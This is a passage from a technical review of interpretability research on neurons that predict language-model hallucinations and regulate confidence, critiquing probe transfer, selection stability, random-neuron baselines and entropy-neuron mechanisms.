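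The datasets differ in task type as well as subject, and only TriviaQA requires free-form answers. Either difference could explain the poor transfer. The TriviaQA probe also did badly on science questions, which are closer to trivia, but this result doesn't separate the two explanations because those questions were multiple-choice and the answer may have been a single letter.

Other results suggest that how well a probe transfers depends a good deal on the task. The probes of Cavus and colleagues transferred between trivia, biomedical and search questions, which all require free-text answers. *Readable but Not Controllable* kept the subject fixed and changed the format. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one set of medical exam questions reached an AUROC of 0.762 on another set, close to the 0.785 of a probe trained on that set. On questions about research abstracts, it reached only 0.630,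 compared with 0.834 for a probe trained on those questions. The three medical models are less informative here because even their own probes were weak on the exam questions.

Some transferred probes were worse than chance. For Nemotron-4B, a small model from Nvidia, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on ethics. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons which predict hallucination in one domain predict correct answers in the other. A simpler explanation is that the probe tracks which answer the model gives, and that the wrong answers are mostly "yes" in one domain and mostly "no" in the other. Suppose a model says "yes" half the time on both tasks. In code, 70% of its "yes" answers and 30% of its "no" answers are wrong, and in ethics these percentages are reversed. A neuron that only tracks whether the answer is "yes" would have an AUROC of 0.7 on code and 0.3 on ethics. Testing the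 probes separately on "yes" and "no" answers would remove this effect.

Individual results in this study are also noisy. The test sets had between 26 and 264 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B on financial sentiment, the main results give an AUROC of 0.890 and a robustness check gives 0.662, a difference as large as the average loss from changing domain. On the 26 ethics examples for the same model, the TriviaQA probe (0.876) scored higher than the ethics probe (0.805).

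The robustness checks used only 20 shuffles for each probe, and many of the p-values are reported as zero. With the usual formula, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction for all 60 probes raises this to 0.0501, so none would pass a 5% threshold. Vaddi and Vaddi report that 57 did. Most of the probes almost certainly detect something, given their AUROCs, but these tests used too few shuffles to show it.

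The overall drop is still unlikely to be noise, because it appears in all five models, ranging from 0.160 to 0.294. It shows that a probe trained on trivia can't serve as a general error detector. Whether H-Neurons differ between fields of knowledge is still unknown, and testing this would require free-text factual questions in every field. It would also help to use the original score, which Vaddi and Vaddi changed by keeping the sign of each activation and not dividing by the length of the layer's output.

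### The same overlap, read in opposite ways

Vaddi and Vaddi trained each probe with five random seeds, and the selected sets of neurons had an average overlap of 0.467. They took this as confirmation that the neurons "reflect genuine signal". Cavus and colleagues found overlaps of 0.45 to 0.69 and treated them as a warning because all were below the 0.7 threshold they had set.

Both readings have some merit. If two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.467 means they share about 64% of their neurons. Chance alone would produce almost no overlap, so the selection reflects something in the data. But more than a third of the neurons in each set are missing from the other, so a researcher can't treat any one set as the model's hallucination neurons.

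The figures may also measure different things. Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, while Vaddi and Vaddi changed the seed and do not say whether this also changed the training questions. L1-penalised logistic regression has a single lowest loss, so with identical data and settings, every seed should lead to nearly the same probe. If only the seed changed, an overlap of 0.467 would be more worrying than the same figure from resampled data, because it would suggest that training stopped before reaching the best solution or that many different sets of neurons did almost equally well.

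To model how near-copies affect these figures, suppose that each place on the list could go to any of g equally good neurons and that the probe picks one at random. Two lists would then match in about one place out of g, and their overlap would be about 1/(2g − 1), which is 0.33 for two interchangeable neurons and 0.05 for ten. Under this model, the observed overlaps would imply fewer than two candidates per place. The real number could be much higher, because near-copies are never exactly equal and the probe can keep picking the same one for a slight advantage. Resampled datasets also share many questions, which makes the lists more alike than lists from entirely new data.

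The correlation between dropped neurons and their replacements can distinguish swapped near-copies from noise. If new neurons on the list are usually highly correlated with the ones they replace, the signal is stable and only the neurons representing it have changed.

If the selection were repeated, an MI ranking would mostly change which neurons near the cut-off were included, and even a stable list could consist of neurons that nearly duplicate one another. With either method, it would be useful to report how much the selected sets overlap, both by individual neuron and by group of correlated neurons.

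### A more stable selection

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the instability. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for academic references on 50 computer science topics, then checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a document's permanent identifier) of each. For each field, they looked for neurons whose CETT scores predicted an error.

They replaced the L1 penalty with an elastic net, which combines the sum of the absolute weights with a smaller penalty on their squares. Suppose two neurons are identical and need a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5, because both pairs have an absolute sum of 1. But the sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.5 when the weight is split evenly, so the elastic net penalty is lower when both neurons are kept.

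They then used stability selection, repeating the selection on 20 random halves of the training data and keeping only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. The squared penalty matters here because, with L1 alone, stability selection could discard a whole group of ten nearly identical neurons if each appeared in only a tenth of the runs. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the process, no neuron passed.

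For each field, between 30 and 224 neurons with positive weights were selected, out of about 1.77 million. Chen and colleagues also cite a formula for the expected number of false positives. In this case, it squares the average number of neurons selected per run and divides by about 354,000. They say the result is well below one, which requires an average well below 595 neurons per run, but they do not report that average.

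They also tested the neurons by changing them and asking the model for new references. For each set of neurons, the table gives the percentage correct for the field that the set was meant to affect.

| Field | Neurons | Unchanged | Silenced | Random silenced | Amplified four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
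| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Silencing the neurons improved titles and authors by more than six points, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues worse. Each condition covered at most 100 references. If the references were independent, the standard error of the difference for titles would be nearly six points, so the 6.5-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

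For titles, most of the gap between 82.8% and the random-neuron result of 59.9% comes from a 16-point drop caused by silencing the random neurons. That drop is surprising, because at most a few hundred of the 1.77 million neurons were silenced, and Vaddi and Vaddi found that random neurons had almost no effect. Until someone explains it, the unchanged model is the safer comparison.

Amplification had much larger effects, but Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Multiplying the title neurons by four also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a specific effect on titles. The stability checks support an association between these neurons and citation errors, but there is still little evidence that silencing the neurons prevents errors.

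## How widely the signal is spread

Even if a set of H-Neurons predicts errors well, thousands of other neurons might predict them just as well. Comparing the chosen neurons with other sets of the same size can test this. A simple model shows roughly what to expect if every neuron carries a weak version of the same signal.

### Many weak neurons with shared noise

Suppose each neuron's activation follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers, but its mean is higher for wrong answers by d standard deviations, which we call the neuron's class separation. The neuron's AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose also that the neurons share some noise, so the activations of any two have correlation r among answers of the same class.

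Now add up the activations of N such neurons. The gap between the class averages grows to Nd. The variance of the sum is N + N(N − 1)r, because there are N variances of 1 and N(N − 1) covariances of r. Dividing the gap by the square root of the variance gives the combined separation:

d_N = d √(N / (1 + (N − 1)r)).

With d = 0.4 and r = 0.1, a single neuron has an AUROC of 0.61. Fifty neurons together reach about 0.80, and 300 reach 0.81. Adding neurons averages out their private noise but not the noise they share, so the combined separation approaches a limit of d/√r, or about 1.26, and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.814.

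In this model, any 300 neurons do as well as any other 300. Ranking neurons by mutual information would not reveal this, because each neuron scores about 0.028 bits regardless of how many others carry the signal.

Equivalently, each neuron in the model is a noisy copy of one underlying signal with a separation of 1.26. Some copies could be less noisy than others, so the table compares ordinary neurons with strong ones, which have d = 0.8 and therefore a noise correlation of 0.4 with each other. The last column shows ordinary neurons with no shared noise.

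| Neurons in the set | Ordinary (d = 0.4) | Strong (d = 0.8) | Ordinary, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.714 | 0.611 |
| 10 | 0.742 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| 50 | 0.795 | 0.811 | 0.977 |
| 300 | 0.811 | 0.814 | above 0.999 |

The strong neurons' advantage is 0.10 when neurons are used one at a time, but only 0.003 in sets of 300. Ranking neurons correctly therefore helps a lot when choosing a tiny set, but hardly at all when choosing a large one.

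The model also shows that one of the diagnostics from Cavus and colleagues can miss redundancy. The diagnostic counts how many selected neurons have a partner correlated above 0.7, and such near-copies are evidence of redundancy. But two ordinary neurons in the model have a correlation of only about 0.13 across all answers, so the diagnostic would find no partners even though every neuron in the set is replaceable.

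The ceiling of 0.814 exists because the shared noise affects these neurons in exactly the same way as the signal does. If another neuron carried the noise without the signal, a linear probe could use it to subtract the noise and do better, as with the neuron that tracks only question length.

### The axes matter

Whether a signal looks concentrated in a few hidden-state dimensions also depends on the choice of axes. For example, a hidden state might have two coordinates, u and v, each of which is always +1 or −1. Suppose half the answers are wrong, u is +1 on exactly those answers, and v is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The MI with error is then 1 bit for u and zero for v.

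Rotating the state by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. On half of the answers, the first is √2 or −√2 and reveals the label. On the other half it is zero and reveals nothing, so its MI with the label is 0.5 bits. The second coordinate also has 0.5 bits, and it is non-zero exactly when the first is zero, so together they still carry 1 bit. A ranking of individual coordinates by MI now has two at 0.5 bits each at the top, instead of one at 1 bit.

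The effect is much larger in a real hidden state. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a separation of 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, and the others are pure noise of the same size. After a random rotation, a typical coordinate would have a separation of about 2/64, or 0.03, and an AUROC of 0.51. The ranking would reveal almost nothing, although a linear probe with enough data could still recover the whole signal.

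Rotating the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *ARO* (2026) explains that this holds even with RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by its root-mean-square size, because rotating a vector doesn't change its size. Real models often then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists these gains among the things that tie a model to its axes.

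De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested how much the axes of trained models mean, using 12 models from six families. They took a target, such as a unit in another model, and found the coordinate that correlated with it best on part of the data. They then measured the correlation on the rest of the data, and repeated the procedure after rotating the hidden state at random. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The gap is small, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. They also matched linguistic features better, such as whether an invented word has the right ending.

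A rotation fitted to the targets did far better than the original axes, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". Nearly all the original axes' advantage appeared during training. De Varda and colleagues did not test labels for error or uncertainty. If the result carries over, Ji and colleagues' eight dimensions are probably a little better than eight random directions, but directions fitted to the label would be much better still.

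### Superposition and the case for neurons

Superposition is one reason to expect signals to be spread across several neurons. It is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other.

A model can fit three features into two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, measuring along its direction gives 1, while measuring along either of the other two gives −0.5. Setting negative values to zero then leaves only the active feature. If two features are active together, measuring along either of their directions gives only 0.5, so the scheme works best when features are rarely active at the same time. Each coordinate responds to more than one feature. If one of the features were "this answer is probably wrong", it would have a clear direction but no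 coordinate of its own, and the coordinates that responded to it would also respond to unrelated features.

Feed-forward neurons are more likely to be meaningful axes because, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, their non-linear function prevents them from being freely rotated. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

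In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared feed-forward neurons with coordinates of the feed-forward block's output. For each kind of unit, they looked for the smallest set that let Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs when every other unit was fixed at its average value. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller, and they suggest that the non-linear function explains the difference. With a better method of choosing neurons, about 200 were enough for near-perfect results, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two.

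This is good evidence that a few neurons can handle a specific grammatical task. But superposition can also occur among neurons, and de Varda and colleagues point out that a meaningful axis may still respond to several features. Experiments are needed to determine whether error is concentrated in as few neurons as verb agreement is.

### Random neurons against selected ones

Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared selected and random neurons in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, using activations recorded at the last token of the prompt. Their NeuroActiSep score is a kind of mean difference. For each neuron, they take the final activation minus the gate's value before the non-linear function, average this separately for hallucinated and truthful answers, and multiply the gap between the two averages by the length of the neuron's output column.

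In the main comparison, each set had as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions. For Mistral-7B, that is 4,096 out of 458,752 neurons. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on the dataset used for selection. The random row is an average over 50 draws.

| Input to the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
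| Low-scoring neurons with high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Final hidden state | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The random neurons did slightly better than the selected ones in all three models. The gap is 0.015 on two of them, but on Mistral it is smaller than the variation between folds, so that result is best treated as a tie. Leakage can't explain the random neurons' advantage, because Derogar Odolou and colleagues ranked the neurons inside each training fold, and ranking them on the test data would have favoured the selected set anyway.

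The choice of 4,096 neurons matters, since the low-scoring sets did much worse. The lowest-scoring neurons may have failed partly because their activations hardly vary. The researchers did not rescale the inputs to their linear probes, and the L2 penalty discourages the large weights needed to amplify very small inputs. The high-variance set largely avoids this problem and still reached only 0.57 to 0.60.

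A random draw of 4,096 neurons contains about 41 from the top 1% of the ranking. Those 41 could account for much of the draw's performance, since 16 selected neurons were enough to beat a linear probe on the final hidden state on TriviaQA. The signal therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, but unevenly. Random draws that exclude the top 1% would show how much those 41 contribute.

The selected neurons might have lost their advantage because they carry much of the same information. Most come from the upper layers, and in five of six combinations of model and test dataset, the best results came from rankings restricted to the first half or three quarters of the layers. Overfitting could also explain some of the gap. A linear probe can usually fit random labels perfectly if it has fewer than two training examples per input feature, and here it had about 5,300 examples for 4,096 features.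 The L2 penalty reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it.

Derogar Odolou and colleagues took sets of the top 4 to 256 neurons and compared each with 250 random sets drawn from the same layers in the same proportions. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every size, and the gaps were largest for the smallest sets. AUROC stopped improving early, peaking at 512 neurons for Mistral and 256 for the other two models.

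Results were mixed on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The selected neurons led in sets of up to 64 neurons for Mistral and, narrowly, up to 128 for Llama, but never for Qwen. This may be because the researchers selected the neurons using facts the model gets wrong, while the model may have learned a popular misconception very well.

Replacing the linear probe on the selected neurons with a non-linear one raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.802 to 0.843 for Mistral and from 0.742 to 0.833 for Qwen. Only the non-linear probes used rescaled inputs. If the rescaling doesn't explain the improvement, the neurons carry information that a weighted sum misses, so they aren't just noisy copies of a single signal.

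### A sweep over set sizes in medical models

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues made a similar comparison within a single layer. They had three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B each answer about 21,000 questions from four medical datasets. For each model, they chose the layer where a linear probe worked best and ranked that layer's neurons by how far each one's AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction. They then trained probes on the top k neurons and on k random ones, for a range of k.

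Selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50. By about 300 neurons, random sets did as well as selected ones, and both outperformed a probe on the whole layer. The table shows the AUROCs, along with the score from knowing only which dataset each question came from. This last column is calculated from the error counts that Vankadaru and colleagues report for each dataset.

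| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

The paper describes five-fold cross-validation for the probes but does not specify whether the neurons were ranked inside the folds. This probably matters little, because with this many questions the best of 14,336 unrelated neurons would reach an AUROC of only about 0.52 by chance. Any leakage from the test folds would have helped the selected neurons, so it can't explain why random ones caught up, though it could slightly exaggerate the selected neurons' lead in the smallest sets.

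The whole-layer probe almost certainly did worse because it overfit. The layers have 11,008 or 14,336 neurons, and each training set had about 16,700 answers, or fewer than two per neuron. A probe on 500 neurons had more than 30 answers per neuron. Vankadaru and colleagues also trained L1 probes on every neuron in the same layers, and these beat the whole-layer probe in all four models, with AUROCs of 0.804, 0.800, 0.766 and 0.854. This is the best evidence of overfitting, because it shows that the extra neurons did not remove any information. The standard probe had too little data to use them well, and a stronger L2 penalty would probably have closed much of the gap.

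### Error or type of question?

Pooling the datasets makes these results harder to interpret, as it did for Ji and colleagues' ranking. Meditron got 74% of one set of exam questions wrong, but less than 5% of a set of automatically generated questions about research abstracts. The two kinds of question look so different that almost any few hundred neurons should be enough to tell them apart, and that alone would help predict which answers are wrong.

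For PMC-LLaMA, 500 random neurons scored 0.763, while knowing only which dataset a question came from gives 0.758. Probes trained and tested within a single set of exam questions reached only 0.600 and 0.586 for this model. The sweep for PMC-LLaMA may therefore have measured how widely the model represents the type of question, and Meditron's results have the same problem. The results are most convincing for Llama-3.1-8B, because its probe scored far above the dataset-only score and reached at least 0.785 within every dataset. Repeating the sweep inside each dataset would show whether random neurons also catch up at predicting errors on similar questions.

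The same doubt applies to two other results that Vankadaru and colleagues cite as evidence of a distributed signal. They compared the prompt with the start of the answer and found that, on average, about three or fewer of the top 50 neurons were the same. Yet the two sets of activations arranged the questions in similar ways, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1 on centred kernel alignment, a measure that ignores rotations. The researchers conclude that one pattern passes through different neurons at different positions. That could well be right, but two sets of activations that both separate exam questions from abstract questions would also score highly.

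The first principal component, the main direction of variation in the layer, accounted for 48% to 77% of the variance. Used alone, it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, this AUROC was within 0.005 of the dataset-only score.

The evidence that the ranking is unstable is more convincing. Switching from raw activation to the CETT score kept only one to four of the top 50 neurons, but changed the best probe's AUROC by less than 0.006. Many different lists of top neurons therefore predict these labels about equally well, whatever the labels reflect.

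### Steering a redundant signal

If many neurons carry the same signal, changing a few of them should have little effect, because the others still carry it. *Readable but Not Controllable* reports failed attempts to steer selected neurons across 16 combinations of model and dataset, which partly fit this explanation.

Vankadaru and colleagues also tried shifting a whole layer's activations at once, either along the first principal component or along the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct answers. They derived these directions from 80% of the data, tested them on the rest, and compared them with unrelated directions and with an intervention of zero strength. These shifts did not reliably correct answers either.

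Redundancy within a layer can't explain why shifting the whole layer failed. Other layers might carry the signal too, or the signal might not affect the model's answer. The directions used for the shift could also have been wrong. If they were computed from the pooled data, they would point largely from one type of question to another, and there is no reason to expect that moving along them would correct a medical fact. The experiments also changed only one layer at a time, so they don't show whether changing several layers together would work.

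### Why random H-Neuron baselines were weak

Gao and colleagues' random baselines for H-Neurons seem to conflict with these results. On TriviaQA, random neurons had an accuracy of 56% to 68%, compared with 70% to 84% for H-Neurons. Differences in method explain most of this apparent conflict.

Set size matters most. In Mistral-7B, about 160 neurons, or 0.35 in every thousand, were H-Neurons. Llama-3.1-8B had only about nine. At these sizes, the shared-noise model predicts a lead for good neurons. Derogar Odolou and colleagues also found one at similar sizes on TriviaQA, so the two studies agree on that dataset.

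The studies also drew their random neurons from different layers. Vankadaru and colleagues used the single most informative layer, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues, for their small sets, used the same layers as the selected neurons. Gao and colleagues don't mention matching layers, so their random sets probably included many neurons from early layers, where Derogar Odolou and colleagues found little information about errors.

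Token position may have widened the gap further. The H-Neuron probes used the answer tokens and also had to learn to ignore other tokens, so only a quarter of their training examples were in the positive class, whereas the test set was balanced. A weak probe trained this way could easily classify too many wrong answers as correct, which would lower its accuracy but not its AUROC. Accuracy also looks lower than AUROC for the same probe. With normally distributed scores and the best cut-off, 61.7% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66.

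Gao and colleagues tested each dataset separately, so differences between datasets could not raise the scores of their random neurons, whereas in the medical study they could. A fairer test would use one model and one dataset, draw the random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones, and report AUROC for sets of 10 to 5,000 neurons, both at the end of the prompt and at the answer words.

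### A comparison with mouse cortex

Neuroscientists have found a similar pattern in brains. In *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 11,523 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse looking at 32 natural images. An observer who doesn't know which image the mouse is seeing has 5 bits of uncertainty. The researchers estimate that 71 randomly drawn neurons would halve that uncertainty, and that 513 would bring the information to within 1% of the maximum. Uncertainty fell about three times as fast with neurons that responded significantly to the images as with the others, so selection reduced the number needed, but large enough random sets were also sufficient.

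These estimates assume that neurons have no shared noise once the image is known, as in the last column of the shared-noise table. Under that assumption, adding neurons always helps until no uncertainty is left. Li and colleagues found that the assumption only partly described the correlations in visual cortex for natural images, and that it failed for the strongly correlated cells of a salamander's retina. In the worked example, the same assumption would give 50 language-model neurons an AUROC of 0.98 instead of 0.80.

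## Neurons and directions that change confidence

A neuron that predicts uncertainty may have no effect on it. One neuron might fire on obscure names, which the model often gets wrong, but have output weights too small to affect later computation. Another might make the next-token probabilities more even whenever it fires. Both can have high MI with uncertainty, because MI depends on a neuron's activations and not on its output weights. Two neurons with identical activations get the same score even if one has output weights a hundred times larger.

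### Ablation and scaling

To find out what a neuron does, researchers change its activation while the model runs and compare the outputs. Ablation replaces the activation with a fixed value. Zero ablation uses zero, while mean ablation uses the neuron's average over some reference text, which removes the variation but keeps the neuron's usual contribution. Clipping resets the activation to the mean only when it is above the mean. Activation scaling multiplies the activation by a factor, as Gao and colleagues did with H-Neurons.

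All of these can mislead if the model has backup neurons. Suppose neurons A and B both fire on unfamiliar names but not familiar ones, and the model hedges if at least one fires.

| Intervention | Unfamiliar name | Familiar name |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hedges | Answers |
| Silence A | Hedges | Answers |
| Silence A and B | Answers | Answers |
| Triple A's activation | Hedges | Answers |
| Force A to fire | Hedges | Hedges |

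Silencing A has no effect because B takes over. Tripling A also has no effect, because one active neuron is enough on unfamiliar names and A's activation is zero on familiar ones. Only silencing both neurons or forcing A to fire shows that A matters. If ablating a neuron changes nothing, the model can do without it, but the neuron may still contribute. Forcing a neuron to fire shows that it can change the output, but the model might never activate it that way on ordinary text.

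Backup neurons seem to be common. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024) studied a replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 models and found many neurons that respond to the same word as another neuron. Few of these pairs had nearly identical weights, so the two neurons may respond differently to rarer inputs. They warn that this redundancy complicates ablation studies.

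### An unusual neuron in GPT-2

The same paper describes the first known entropy neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found it by looking at weights. Training penalised large weights, so they expected neurons with large weights to be doing something important. In one version of GPT-2 Medium, neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer, had the 15th largest weights but the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron. Logits are the scores that the output matrix gives to each possible next token, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

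p(token) = e^(its logit) / Σ e^(each logit).

They fixed this neuron's activation at different values and did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the entropy neuron's activation increased the average entropy of the next-token distribution but barely changed where the correct token ranked. They also found a neuron in layer 22 whose output pointed in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. Raising its activation lowered the average entropy, so they called it an anti-entropy neuron.

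The paper cautions that fixing the activation does not show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text, and that raising the activation sometimes lowered the entropy.

### How entropy neurons work

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism. It depends on LayerNorm, a step just before the output matrix that centres the hidden state and divides it by its standard deviation:

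1. The neuron adds a vector to the final hidden state, in a direction that the output matrix barely reads.
2. This makes the hidden state larger overall.
3. LayerNorm divides by the larger size, so every other part of the state shrinks.
4. The output matrix produces smaller logits, and softmax turns these into a flatter distribution.

For example, ignore the centring and suppose the hidden state has length 3 and lies entirely in directions that affect the logits. The neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to those directions. By Pythagoras, the total length rises from 3 to 5, so after normalisation every logit is 3/5 of its previous value.

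| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.876 | 3 | 0.740 |
| B | 3 | 0.118 | 1.8 | 0.223 |
| C | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.037 |

The entropy rises from 0.58 to 0.98 bits, but the order of the logits stays the same because they are all multiplied by the same positive number. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, has the same effect.

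The change also works as a hedge. A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. The neuron increases the loss from 0.13 to 0.30 nats if A is correct and reduces it from 5.13 to 3.30 nats if C is correct. This can lower the average loss of an overconfident model, because the loss rises slightly when the model is right and falls much more when it is wrong.

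The geometry may also explain why raising the neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy. If a hidden state of length 5 has a component of length 4 opposite to the neuron's output, the neuron can cancel that component. The hidden state's length then falls to 3, and the logits grow by two thirds. An anti-entropy neuron could work in the same way.

### Finding the neurons from their weights

Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. To measure the direct effect, they took the cosine between the neuron's output column and each token's row of the output matrix, then calculated the variance of these cosines across the vocabulary. They used the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

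They then asked how a large vector could have so little effect on the logits. A singular value decomposition splits the output matrix into separate directions and gives the strength of its response to each. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the response drops to almost nothing for about the last dozen. Stolfo and colleagues call these the effective null space and measure how much of a neuron's output column w lies in it:

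ρ = (length of the part of w in the null space) / (length of w).

With 12 null directions out of 768, a random column would have a ρ of about 0.125. The six entropy neurons selected in GPT-2 Small wrote almost entirely to the null space.

To test whether the effect works through LayerNorm, they mean-ablated each neuron twice. The first time, they let LayerNorm's divisor change as usual, which gave the total effect on loss. The second time, they held the divisor at its original value, which left only the direct effect. The two effects were about the same for 100 random neurons, but for the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total. They measured the average absolute change in loss, so increases on correct predictions did not cancel decreases on wrong ones.

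Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in every model family they tested, but LayerNorm's share of the effect ranged from 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma to about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2. They suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the model, makes these neurons more likely to form. Of two otherwise identical Pythia models, the one trained with dropout had an output matrix that responded less to its weakest directions.

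*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides an independent test. It fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, with only a small increase in loss. It reports that these neurons are inactive in the resulting models, as expected from the mechanism. Those models were also overconfident, but the inactive neurons only partly explained this. Ablating the top three in GPT-2 Medium made the entropies of the versions with and without LayerNorm match, but a difference in loss of about 0.06 remained.

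### Hedging on repeated text

The clearest example of an entropy neuron is neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small (11.2378). On ordinary web text, Stolfo and colleagues found that the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2-7B showed the same pattern.

They then gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. On the second copy, the model can find the current token in the first copy and predict the token that followed it. Attention heads called induction heads do this, and the model's loss and entropy both fall sharply. Neuron 11.2378 becomes more active on the second copy. When the researchers clipped its activation to its average on the first copy, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%.

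This is a large effect for one neuron, but the absolute change may have been modest because entropy was already low on the second copy. The effect was smaller on natural text with a repeated run of six tokens, where clipping the neuron reduced entropy by up to 20%. Clipping two of the other five entropy neurons slightly increased entropy on the artificial text, so the term "entropy neuron" describes a mechanism and does not imply that the neuron always increases entropy.

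Stolfo and colleagues also traced part of what activates the neuron. Disabling the most important induction head, by making it attend only to the first token, cut the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text left the activation at about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating, and less to which token comes next. It is most active where the model is unusually confident, so it is a poor candidate for detecting missing knowledge.

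### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found a second type of neuron, which changes confidence without relying on LayerNorm. When a model knows little about the next token, a sensible default is to predict each token in proportion to how common it is. They computed this default distribution from Pythia 410M's training data and found that the model's predictions were closer to it when the predictions had higher entropy.

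A token-frequency neuron raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Suppose one token is 100 times as common as another, and a neuron adds half the natural logarithm of each token's frequency to that token's logit. The odds of the common token relative to the rare one then rise by a factor of √100, or 10. Unlike shrinking all the logits by the same factor, this can change which token ranks first.

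To find these neurons, the researchers ablated each last-layer neuron twice, once letting the logits change along the frequency direction and once preventing that change. For some neurons, preventing it removed much of the effect on loss. One of them, 23.417, moves the predictions towards the default and increases entropy. It does this by suppressing common tokens, because the model tends to give them more probability than their frequency warrants.

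The neuron's effect also depends on the text. On repeated passages, clipping 23.417 increased entropy, which suggests that its activity there makes the model more confident. Calling it just an "uncertainty neuron" would leave out this change of direction.

### Entropy neurons in later models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They found candidates in all five, but the criterion of large output weights failed in Llama-3-8B, where neurons with the other properties had smaller output weights than average. They therefore selected neurons whose effect on the logits had low variance and which had a high share of their output in the null space. This gave about 6 to 14 neurons per model.

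They tested whether these neurons discourage copying, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, answer "France" from memory, or give some other answer. The table shows how often the source of the answer changed when they fixed the neurons' activations at different values. The low and high values are three standard deviations below and above the mean, or the observed minimum and maximum where those are closer to the mean.

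| Model | Mean (%) | Low value (%) | High value (%) | Most common value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 93.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 99.5 | 0.1 |

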